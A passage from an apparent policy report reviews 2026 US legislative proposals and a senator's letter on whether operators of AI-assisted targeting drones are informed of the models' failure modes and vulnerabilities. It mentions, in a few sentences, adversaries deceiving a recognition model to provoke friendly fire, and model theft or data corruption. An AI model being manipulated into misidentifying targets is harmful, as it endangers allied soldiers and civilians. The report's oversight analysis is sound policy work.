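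The program had not become law at the last public update. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk reported that the House version would still establish the program. A Senate vote to begin considering that chamber's version had failed on 14 July, by 50 votes to 46. Negotiations were apparently still open in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees.

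#### Senate bill S.4656

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would come closer to informing operators. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill, S.4656, on 2 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. It covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, including recommending targets for lethal operations, so it would apply to the drone's model.

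Before such a system could begin operating, an official at or above the level of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to ensure that the department had documented the system's known limitations and failure modes. Each system would also need an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, sufficiently trained on both. "Failure modes" is more specific than the directive's "limitations", and a training course that left out a known way to deceive the model would be hard to defend.

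It is unclear whether the drone's operator would receive this training. The operator approves each target, so they could be part of the accountable chain. But a separate provision on notifying Congress lists "accountable human decision-makers and operators", which suggests that the drafters saw decision-makers and operators as different people. The bill requires training appropriate to the system and clear procedures for operators to override it or shut it down, but neither requirement expressly covers the weaknesses.

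The bill's reporting rules would not require anyone to tell operators about a weakness. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models would have to report theft of a model or corruption of its data within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities within seven days. The reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Secretary of Defense would pass them to contracting, technology, acquisition and cyber officials. Congress would get a notice within seven days of an initial report. The department could add other recipients, but the bill does not list the units that use the system or the system's safety office. A small recognition model built for one drone would probably be exempt unless the department designated it a frontier model.

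In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed another bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It has the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines, and companies would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. This information would go to the department's leadership, and Vincent mentions no requirement to share it with crews.

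#### Senator Gallego's letter

In a letter of 12 June 2026 on the update of the autonomous-weapons directive, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

Gallego also suggested that an enemy might cause such an incident on purpose, because if an American weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the ally might restrict US access to its bases or airspace. An enemy might therefore attempt a deception even if the strike had little military value. A team that models the enemy's decision, as in the earlier drone example, would have to include this political gain, which could greatly raise the estimated attack rate.

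The letter contained six questions for the department, with answers due by 26 June. They included how the department would prevent friendly fire and how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation designed to cause friendly fire. One was whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory, but none was about whether American operators had been briefed on the weaknesses of the weapons they use. The letter is only a request for information, so it does not require the department to brief operators.
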